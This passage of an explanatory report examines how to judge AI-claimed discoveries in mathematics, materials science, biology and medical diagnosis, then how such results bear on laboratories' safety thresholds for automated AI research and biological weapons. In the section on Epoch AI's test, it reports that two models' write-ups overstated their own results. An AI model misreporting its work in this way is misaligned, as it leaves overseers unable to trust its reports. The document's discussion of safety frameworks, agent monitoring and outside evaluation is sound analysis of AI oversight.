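The problems are also very different. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the internal model behind OpenAI's October 6 release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, had attempted about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI claimed progress on 372 of them and full solutions for 63% of those, or about 6% of all those attempted. GPT-6 Astra's rate on First Proof was 70%. The internal model is surely at least as strong as GPT-6 Astra, so the open problems must have been much harder.

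GPT-6 Astra's results also show how much the choice of problems matters. Its First Proof runs cost an average of $3.60 per problem, while the pre-release version that Adamczewski and Bloom tested resolved two of their 68 conjectures on a budget of up to $300 each. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second test required proofs in Lean, but a budget about 80 times as large did not come close to making up for the harder problems.

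However, an open problem isn't necessarily a hard one. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to public GPT models in up to three rounds. The models proposed proofs or counterexamples for 125, and a model acting as reviewer accepted 84% of these. The median cost of a round was between $0.41 and $1.71. No expert checked the answers, and some were trivial. One counterexample was a group with a single element, a case the conjecture was presumably meant to exclude. The results suggest that many conjectures are open mainly because nobody has spent much time on them.

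Effort also matters, though its effect is harder to measure. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote fewer than half a million on all ten June problems. More effort seems to help on First Proof's problems. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom had built the UCLA harness, later ran a new system with GPT-6 Astra on the October problems, without web access. It solved eight within the time limit and a ninth after the team lifted it. These results are weaker evidence than First Proof's own because a language model compared the answers with the published ones and no referee read the proofs.

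On this evidence, a larger budget or a better harness helps a system solve perhaps two more problems in ten, while moving from short lemmas to well-known open problems can reduce its success rate from 70% to a few percent. Problem difficulty therefore explains most of the difference in success rates. It doesn't explain how a laboratory solves a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes, where the laboratory combined an internal model, an enormous budget and decisions by its staff. To separate those causes, someone would have to test the internal model on First Proof's problems under First Proof's conditions, and give a public model the Navier–Stokes budget.

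## Discoveries that need experiments

A published proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, but much of the evidence for an experimental result stays in the laboratory. When biologists report that a drug killed cancer cells, readers can't tell from the paper whether someone mislabeled a vial, and no program can check the result the way Lean checks a proof. Even a careful experiment can give a wrong result, because cells vary and instruments are imprecise.

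Scientists run controls to separate the effect they are testing from everything else that happens in an experiment. In a drug study, for example, they give some cells the solvent without the drug. They publish raw measurements so that others can redo the analysis, and they share materials such as cell lines. The strongest safeguard is replication, in which a different laboratory repeats the experiment and gets the same result.

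Replication matters because it filters out most false positives. Suppose that 10 of 100 hypotheses are true, and that an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. On average, there will be 8 correct positives and 4.5 false ones, so only 64% of the positives are correct. If a second laboratory repeats the experiments that gave positive results, with the same error rates, about 6.4 true hypotheses and 0.2 false ones will pass again, and 97% of the hypotheses that pass both tests will be true. This works only if the two laboratories' errors are independent. Repeats that use the same contaminated cells, for example, can all give the same wrong result.

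Human scientists' results often fail to replicate. In 2012, researchers at the drug company Amgen reported that they had confirmed the findings of only 6 of 53 prominent cancer papers. A more openly documented project, completed in 2021, repeated 50 experiments from 23 cancer papers and found that the typical effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. It is therefore important to know whether an AI system only suggested a hypothesis, one laboratory has confirmed it, or other laboratories have replicated the finding.

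### The A-Lab's new materials

In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in Nature that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had tried to make 58 compounds in 17 days and had succeeded with 41, all of them new. Two of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, whose GNoME system had predicted a huge number of possible crystals.

The A-Lab's robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and measured how the products scattered X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software calculated the pattern the target compound should produce, adjusted its details to fit the measurement, and judged whether the robots had made the target.

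In 2024, Josh Leeman and colleagues examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They questioned the reliability of the automated fitting and argued that the predictions neglected disorder. Each element has its own positions in a predicted crystal, but in a real one, two similar metals often share the same positions at random, and chemists may have reported this disordered version decades earlier. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, so software that tests only for the ordered one may classify a known material as new.

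Later work supports this objection. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) presents an automated method for finding disordered relatives of a predicted crystal. Of 35 GNoME compounds that the A-Lab had reportedly made, 22 had disordered versions already in the literature. For 16 of those, the method found the same versions that Leeman and colleagues had identified.

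The A-Lab team corrected its paper more than two years after publication. In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The reanalysis upheld the platform's conclusions for 36 of the remaining 40 compounds and was inconclusive for the other four. The team now claims success for 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

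This is still a good result for an automated laboratory, but it no longer supports a claim to have discovered dozens of materials. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes between a predicted candidate, a completed synthesis and a confirmed identity. The reanalysis improved the interpretation of the original measurements, which was possible because the team had kept and published them. It was not a replication, because nobody had to make the compounds again.

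The journal changed the paper's title from "synthesis of novel materials" to "synthesis of inorganic materials", but in June 2026 *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) still listed it under the original title. Novelty remains a problem for newer systems too. According to the title of a critique cited in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), MatterGen, Microsoft's AI for designing materials, "predicts compounds from the training dataset".

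### AlphaFold 3 without its code

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in Nature in May 2024. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins, and AlphaFold 3 also predicted how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The evidence was its accuracy on structures that experimenters had already determined.

Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper with a detailed description of the method but without the code. People could use the program only through a website that limited daily predictions and offered a short list of small molecules. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper, said he had asked for the code and not received it. Peer review is much weaker evidence when the reviewers can't run the program.

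DeepMind released the code that November and let academics request the trained model for noncommercial use. By then, other companies had begun to build similar programs from the published description. In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and several of these programs on about 2,600 structures of proteins bound to small molecules, all newer than the programs' training data. The programs were much less accurate on structures unlike those in their training data. AlphaFold 3 is still very useful, but drug designers need to know about this weakness. Nobody could have run the test on the website, which allowed only a short list of molecules.

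### A hypothesis whose answer was already known

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticize them, and rank them in a tournament using the chess rating system. In 2025, Google asked José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London to test it. According to the college's article *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the team deliberately chose a question they had already investigated in unpublished experiments.

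The question concerned phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage typically has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and each kind of tail fits only certain hosts. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can build their own heads but not tails. Biologists had found the same cf-PICIs in different species of bacteria and wanted to know how they had spread. The Imperial team's experiments showed that the heads can pick up tails from different phages, which lets the cf-PICIs enter whichever species a tail fits.

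After two days, Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first. According to Google's paper in Nature, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), the system reached it independently "with only minimal background information".

That description leaves out an important clue, which New Scientist reported in *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* (2025). The team had supplied its own 2023 paper, which showed that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. At the time, the researchers thought this happened only inside infected cells. They later discovered that cf-PICIs can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that "everything was already published, but in different bits".

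The remaining step was therefore fairly short but not trivial. The team behind the 2023 paper had needed more experiments to take it, and Penadés said that other AI systems had failed to find the answer. New Scientist suggested that Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it missed the apparent limitation that had held the researchers back. If so, the oversight helped in this case, but a reader would want to know whether the system often overlooks limitations that turn out to be real.

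In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) point out that a new hypothesis can take decades to validate. They avoided that wait by testing Co-Scientist on a question whose answer was known but unpublished. But Co-Scientist only suggested the mechanism, and the evidence for it came from people's experiments. The team also assessed the system's other four top hypotheses and found some worth pursuing. Researchers who didn't already know the answer would have had to decide which of the five to test.

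A single success is also weak evidence of how often Co-Scientist is right. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London said in Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* that Google's study was "more of a showcase paper" and that scientists couldn't readily replicate it without working with Google. That has started to change, since Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that it would open Co-Scientist to individual researchers. But they can't fairly repeat the original test because the answer has now been published, so they would need new questions with unpublished answers, much like First Proof's.

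### Who chose which drugs to test

Google also had Co-Scientist propose treatments, and scientists tested some of them in the laboratory. The system looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. For liver fibrosis, a buildup of scar tissue in the liver, it proposed changes in gene regulation to target and drugs that affect them.

According to *Science Research Proposals Made to Order*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, experts chose 5 of 30 top-ranked leukemia proposals to test, and 3 worked. They chose 3 of 15 for fibrosis, and 2 worked. The success rates for the tested proposals were therefore 60% and 67%, but nobody knows the rates for the full lists. For leukemia, the full-list rate could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 25 untested proposals would have worked, to 93%, if all of them would have.

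According to the Nature paper, an expert clinician took less than an hour to set up the leukemia task and about three hours to review and select the candidates. Those few hours may account for much of the success. If the clinician could quickly recognize the good candidates, the 60% reflects the clinician's knowledge as well as the system's. Testing a random sample of the rejected proposals would help to separate the two, as would having similar experts choose drugs without Co-Scientist.

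The leukemia tests were a standard early screen. Researchers exposed five lines of cancer cells to a range of doses, repeated each test three times, and estimated the dose that halved the cells' survival. The paper reports that all attempts at replication were successful, but these were repeats within the project, not work by another laboratory. It describes its validation as preliminary. Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish and then fail in patients, and Nature Asia notes that the proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

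Researchers tested the fibrosis drugs on organoids, small lab-grown clusters of human liver tissue. One of the two that worked was vorinostat, which US regulators had approved to treat a cancer. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to counter fibrosis. An experiment can confirm that a drug works but not that the idea was new, so experimental claims need a literature search as much as theorems do.

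Unlike a checked proof, a positive experimental result is less convincing if the laboratory tested many hypotheses and reported only the successes. Readers therefore need the full ranked list of hypotheses, the reasons for testing some and not others, the standard for success that the team set beforehand, and the result of every test. They also need the raw measurements and enough detail about the cells, drugs and doses for another laboratory to repeat the work.

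Google disclosed some of this. The Nature paper includes all the prompts for Co-Scientist's agents, and the experts who scored its hypotheses in a separate evaluation didn't know which model had written them. But the paper's data statement excludes the three laboratory studies from the publicly available data. The paper also lists the lack of access to negative results as a limitation of Co-Scientist, which learns mostly from published successes. Publishing the failed proposals would help both readers and future systems.

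Researchers can keep fuller records with a system like Adam, a robot scientist that Ross King and colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam represented its competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Such a system can automatically save the rejected hypotheses and the reasons for each choice.

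### Microsoft's diagnostic study

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 22, 2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a harness that makes language models act as a panel of doctors. Microsoft's claim about what its system can do is similar to a claim of scientific discovery, although a correct diagnosis isn't a new scientific result. Microsoft made the claim through a journal, with a defined test and a human comparison group.

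MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

These were simulations, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*. The system receives a short summary of a case and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case report, or makes up a realistic result if the system orders a test that the patient never had. Another program, the judge, scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

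The invented results are necessary because a missing result would be a clue that the test was irrelevant. But their value is limited by how well the gatekeeper can predict realistic results, and real tests sometimes give results no one expected. The simulation also leaves out examining a patient and noticing what the patient doesn't mention. The physicians faced these limits too, so the comparison with them is more informative than using the 83% figure to predict performance in a hospital.

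MAI-DxO's measured advantage over physicians depended heavily on whether the physicians could use references. In an earlier version of the work, MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate, according to *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* by Dominic King and Harsha Nori (2025). eMarketer's *Microsoft AI tops human physicians in diagnostic accuracy* noted that those physicians, who averaged 20%, could not consult colleagues or textbooks. Park (2026), in a Korean report for iNews24, wrote that physicians in the Science study scored 22% without references and 36% with them. The system's advantage was therefore 3.7-fold over physicians without references and 2.3-fold over physicians with them. The second figure is the better measure because doctors can look things up in practice.

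The physicians were also the wrong comparison for the hardest cases, because they were generalists working alone and hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams. The emergency cases are better evidence about everyday medicine, because generalists do see patients like those, and the gap of 33 percentage points is still large.

Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian report for InternetUA, explains that much of the improvement came from the underlying language models, with a further gain from Microsoft's harness. The best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the 83% is partly OpenAI's work and should not be credited to MAI-DxO alone.

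Microsoft released the benchmark's code and prompts, along with five synthetic cases that anyone can use. Researchers need a license for the journal's cases and must complete training to get the hospital records. These restrictions are reasonable, given copyright and patients' privacy, and they still let a qualified team repeat the evaluation. Such a team should check whether the models' training data included any of the published cases, because a model could reproduce a diagnosis it had already seen instead of working it out.

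A study from April 2026 came closer to clinical practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on the records of actual emergency patients, among other tasks, and that it matched and often outperformed doctors. The two studies agree, which makes the general claim more believable, but they used different systems and tasks, so neither replicates the other. The emergency patients had already received treatment, so the model's advice could not affect them.

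Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the result a step toward "medical superintelligence". GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports that researchers writing in Nature Medicine consider current benchmarks inadequate for judging such claims and want standardized tests that reflect the complexity of clinical work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess on a study of real patients in emergency and hospital care, which could show whether the extra correct diagnoses lead to better treatment.

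## What a discovery shows about safety thresholds

When an AI system proves a famous theorem or diagnoses a rare disease, people reasonably wonder whether it could also do something dangerous. In their safety frameworks, AI laboratories set capability thresholds in advance for the abilities that would worry them. The most relevant thresholds concern automating AI research and helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no threshold for mathematics, so a proof can only be indirect evidence that a model has crossed one of their thresholds.

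### Thresholds for AI research

Laboratories worry about automated AI research because a model that improves AI could help build a better model, which could improve AI even faster. The table summarizes the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, as revised in July), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

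| Laboratory and level | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI | Full logs of critical development work, ambitious security projects, alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Safeguards before deployment |
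| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automatic, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace | Safeguards during development too |
| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 security |
| Google, automation | The model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 security |

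Google takes its security levels from the research organization RAND's five-level scale for protecting trained models from theft. When a model reaches either of Google's research thresholds, Google also requires a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways.

Anthropic defines doubling the speed of progress as making two years' worth of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double speed it would be 81-fold. Doubling every researcher's productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because research can also depend on other things, such as computing power.

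Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. In July it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if it only offset a slowdown that had other causes. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement, but Anthropic admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not automatically halt the company's work. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but says it can't promise to follow alone. It still commits to delays in some cases, such as when it clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

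Several of these thresholds depend on how fast a laboratory is improving its AI, which can't be measured by whether a model proves a theorem. Google says it may use information about its own research progress to judge whether a model is near a threshold. It doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience should be a good guide to what a model can do in that field.

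### What mathematics and AI research have in common

A discovery is still relevant, because automating research requires long, coherent and original work. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents worked together for days to solve the Euler problem, and a far larger group then solved Navier–Stokes. Agents that lost track of their goal after an hour couldn't do this or complete a serious AI research project. Nobody had published a solution to either problem, so the agents couldn't repeat one from their training data. Some AI research is also mathematical, such as working out why one training method is more stable than another.

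The main objection is that software can check a proof but not whether a research project was worth doing. Developers can use a checker to reward a model for correct proofs during training. When the model later attempts an open problem, the checker can easily discard any number of wrong answers. AI researchers often have to decide whether a small improvement is noise, whether it will hold for a larger model, and whether the question deserves a month of computing. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

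This division is not exact, because AI researchers can often measure their results, for example by timing a program or testing a model on questions it has not seen. A system that excelled at tasks with measurable results could speed up research considerably while people kept making the harder judgments. It might then cross Google's acceleration threshold, which requires faster progress but not full automation.

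OpenAI's staff also made some of the harder judgments in the Navier–Stokes work, such as deciding to move agents to the problem when it looked promising. OpenAI describes a similar division of work in its AI research. On September 6, 2026, a day after the agents finished, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

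*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety laboratory Apollo Research, also finds that decision-making is the least automated part of AI research. But it cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. If that trend continues, agents may not depend on human direction for long. A proof that agents find after people have chosen the problem and redirected the search won't show when that dependence ends.

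### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much a proof should change someone's mind. All the probabilities in it are invented for illustration.

Suppose a reader believes there is a 20% chance that a laboratory's new model has crossed a threshold. The laboratory then announces that the model found a famous proof after a huge search. Suppose also that a model above the threshold would have had a 90% chance of finding the proof, and a model below it would have had a 60% chance because so many agents were working on the problem.

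Of 1,000 models in this position, an average of 200 would be above the threshold, and 180 of them would find the proof. The other 800 would be below it, and 480 of them would also find the proof. Since 180 of the 660 successful models are above the threshold, the reader's belief that the model is above it should rise from 20% to 27%.

The laboratory might also publish records showing that the model proved the theorem in one cheap run without human help. A model below the threshold might have a 0.1 probability of succeeding this way, instead of 0.6. Only 80 of the 800 models below the threshold would then succeed, and 180 of the 260 successful models would be above it. The reader's estimate of the probability that the model is above the threshold should therefore rise to 69%, although the theorem is the same.

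More generally, let p be the starting belief, a the probability that a model above the threshold would produce the evidence, and b the same probability for a model below it. The new belief is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The size of the change depends on the ratio of a to b, which is 1.5 for the huge search and 9 for the cheap run. The starting belief also matters a great deal:

| Starting belief | After a huge search | After one cheap, unaided run |
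|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 32% |
| 20% | 27% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |

The last column somewhat overstates the evidence, because a model above the threshold is also less likely to succeed in one cheap run. If that model's chance of success fell from 0.9 to 0.5, a reader who started at 20% would end at 56%. Choosing among many problems also weakens the evidence. If a laboratory tried hundreds of open problems, models on both sides of the threshold might be almost certain to solve at least one, so announcing one solution would hardly change the reader's belief.

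Nobody knows how likely a model above the threshold is to make a given discovery, or how likely a model below it is. Estimating the first probability would require several models already known to be above the threshold. A laboratory could estimate the second more easily, by giving the same problem and budget to an older model that it had judged to be below the threshold. If the older model also solved the problem, the discovery would be poor evidence of a dangerous new ability.

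### What OpenAI said about its Navier–Stokes model

In the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI described its internal model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and still improving in training. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that this was the company's own qualitative assessment and that no controlled comparison showed the size of the advantage. OpenAI also wrote that it had monitored and isolated the agents, as it does when evaluating its other leading models, but did not say where the model stood relative to any safety threshold.

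This information would have been useful before any release. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. By September 5, thousands of agents were already running on the unfinished Navier–Stokes model.

OpenAI has published such judgments for other models. In the system card, or safety document, released with GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and said it had not reached High in AI self-improvement. In a later post on cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

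OpenAI may have had a good reason for the missing assessment. It announced the Navier–Stokes result only 11 days after it began training the model, and further training can quickly make an assessment out of date. But the cybersecurity post shows the company can announce a provisional judgment and admit its uncertainty. It could have done the same on September 8, or said it had not finished its tests.

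A published classification would still have depended on OpenAI's own judgment. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card. Biology had two, including a US government institute. In May 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published a separate framework on legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

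### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Outside evaluators have examined Anthropic's research threshold much more closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's work in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, conducted about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

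METR used an index that combines benchmark scores into a single measure of capability to estimate that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

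These results fall on both sides of the factor of two in Anthropic's threshold, so they don't show whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic also has to judge whether AI plausibly caused much of the doubling. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which would be enough to meet this condition, but called its guess substantially uncertain.

Anthropic had sounded more confident in public than in private. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the company's public risk report of August described AI as speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models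 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has since said it may soon meet its own definition.

METR's findings are better evidence about the threshold than any proof, because METR measured the pace of progress itself. But outsiders can't fully check them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers.

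METR's main conclusion also covers only "well-specified tasks", which makes it more similar to the evidence from mathematics than it first appears, since proving a theorem is about as well specified as a task can be. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the finding without this qualification, as a doubling of the speed at which Anthropic develops its AI systems.

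The amount of computing a laboratory uses for training is a less reliable guide to its progress than it seems, though outsiders who can't see its benchmarks have sometimes relied on it. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of the computing used had typically been too high.

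Kaplan's account partly supports treating mathematical discoveries as a warning. If progress depends mostly on better algorithms, a system that can invent them would be very valuable for AI research. But he also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for that research. A mathematical agent can test an idea by reasoning about it, while an AI researcher often has to pay for a training run to find out whether it works.

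### Tests of research work

METR's time horizons agree best with the headline discoveries. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In a November 2026 post on how well AI models can do AI research, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers.

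A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, at which it succeeds half the time. The 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes run took are not a time horizon, because they measure the agents' working time. Mathematicians had studied the problem for about 90 years. A laboratory can also announce a discovery after one success, which doesn't show that the model would succeed on half the tasks of that length.

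METR's results also weaken the argument that AI is only good at mathematics. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks, which are a large part of AI research. They were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though measurements on those tasks are less reliable.

OpenAI's figures on its own research are less impressive. A second report with the main title *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists these figures:

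| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. So a company whose agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in September was still getting failures on most half-day research tasks in October.

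However, the success rate for the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months. The rates may understate the improvement if researchers gave their agents harder tasks as the agents became more capable, or overstate it if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves. In September, OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with measures of what its agents and researchers were doing, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

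Epoch AI ran a test closer to discovery in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had already produced the cycle double cover proof, and Claude Fable 5 had found the Jacobian counterexample. Inferring from these famous discoveries that the two models could do original AI research would have been too optimistic, at least for this task.

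The lack of an automatic check can't fully explain the failure, because the models could measure how well their methods worked. Each measurement required an experiment, though, and a Lean check usually takes much less compute than training a model. The overstated write-ups also suggest that the models had trouble judging their own evidence. Lean would have rejected an overstated proof, but someone at Epoch AI had to notice the overstatement in these reports.

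In the worked example, such a failure could undo most of what a proof had added. Suppose the same model took both tests, and its probability of failing Epoch's was 0.3 if it were above the threshold and 0.95 if it were below. A reader who was at 69% after the cheap, unaided proof would drop to 42%. A reader who was at 27% after the huge search would drop to 11%, well below the original 20%. These probabilities are invented too, and a single task deserves less weight if it was unusually hard for AI.

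Epoch AI's result may also date quickly. Two newer models did better, although neither fully solved the task and both already knew about the human method. Any test built around a discovery has this problem once the discovery is public, so evaluators will keep needing unpublished methods, just as First Proof's organizers need unpublished proofs.

### Thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds for biology, and the lower one concerns known weapons. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold when it can significantly help people who have basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic then uses software to block dangerous requests, gives trusted users restricted exemptions, continually searches for ways around these protections, and strengthens security. OpenAI's lower threshold,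 called High, is similar and requires safeguards before deployment.

The higher levels are about new weapons. Anthropic's applies if a well-funded team could develop and deploy a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 by using a model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists. The company would then extend its protections to more kinds of use and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make one from start to finish without people.

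Google has a single critical level, which a model reaches if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. At that level, Google recommends security slightly above RAND's level 2 and requires a safety case before release. Google also tracks a lower level, at which the possible harm would be significant but not severe.

People learn almost nothing about the lower thresholds from a mathematical discovery, because laboratories already apply the safeguards those thresholds require. OpenAI did so for GPT-5.2-Codex, and Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for known weapons, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026).

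A discovery is slightly more relevant to the higher thresholds, since a model that does the work of a scarce mathematician might also replace other scarce experts. But biologists also rely on practical skills that are hard to learn from text, such as noticing that cells look unhealthy. Google's Co-Scientist is more relevant evidence than a theorem because it proposed biological mechanisms and treatments, but people did all the experiments. In November 2026, the month of the Riemann proof, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give warning of a sudden jump.

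*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is much better evidence about the lower thresholds than any proof, because participants had to do the physical work. It also supports the view that success on written problems may not carry over to the laboratory.

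The trial does not show that AI was useless to the novices, since a trial of 153 people can miss a small effect. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind current models. Laboratories can reasonably keep their safeguards despite the result, because the harm from wrongly removing them could be enormous. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out whether those models would help novices more.

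## Disclosures that would let outsiders judge

A laboratory that announces a discovery already has most of the evidence outsiders lack, including records of which model ran, what staff typed, how many runs failed, and whether anyone had tested the model for dangerous abilities. In 2026, mathematicians and safety researchers drew up lists of what laboratories should disclose. The disclosures on the mathematicians' lists would answer most questions about where a theorem came from, but they leave out nearly everything a reader needs to judge whether the model is dangerous.

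### What mathematicians want published

The best-known list is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025. Tao notes that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Eleven of its 23 recommendations are for individual mathematicians, who should add a section to each paper on the tools and computing they used, search for sources that a model failed to cite, and say so when they can't establish where an idea came from. Human authors remain responsible for both the proof and the citations. Professional organizations should insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts only as supplements.

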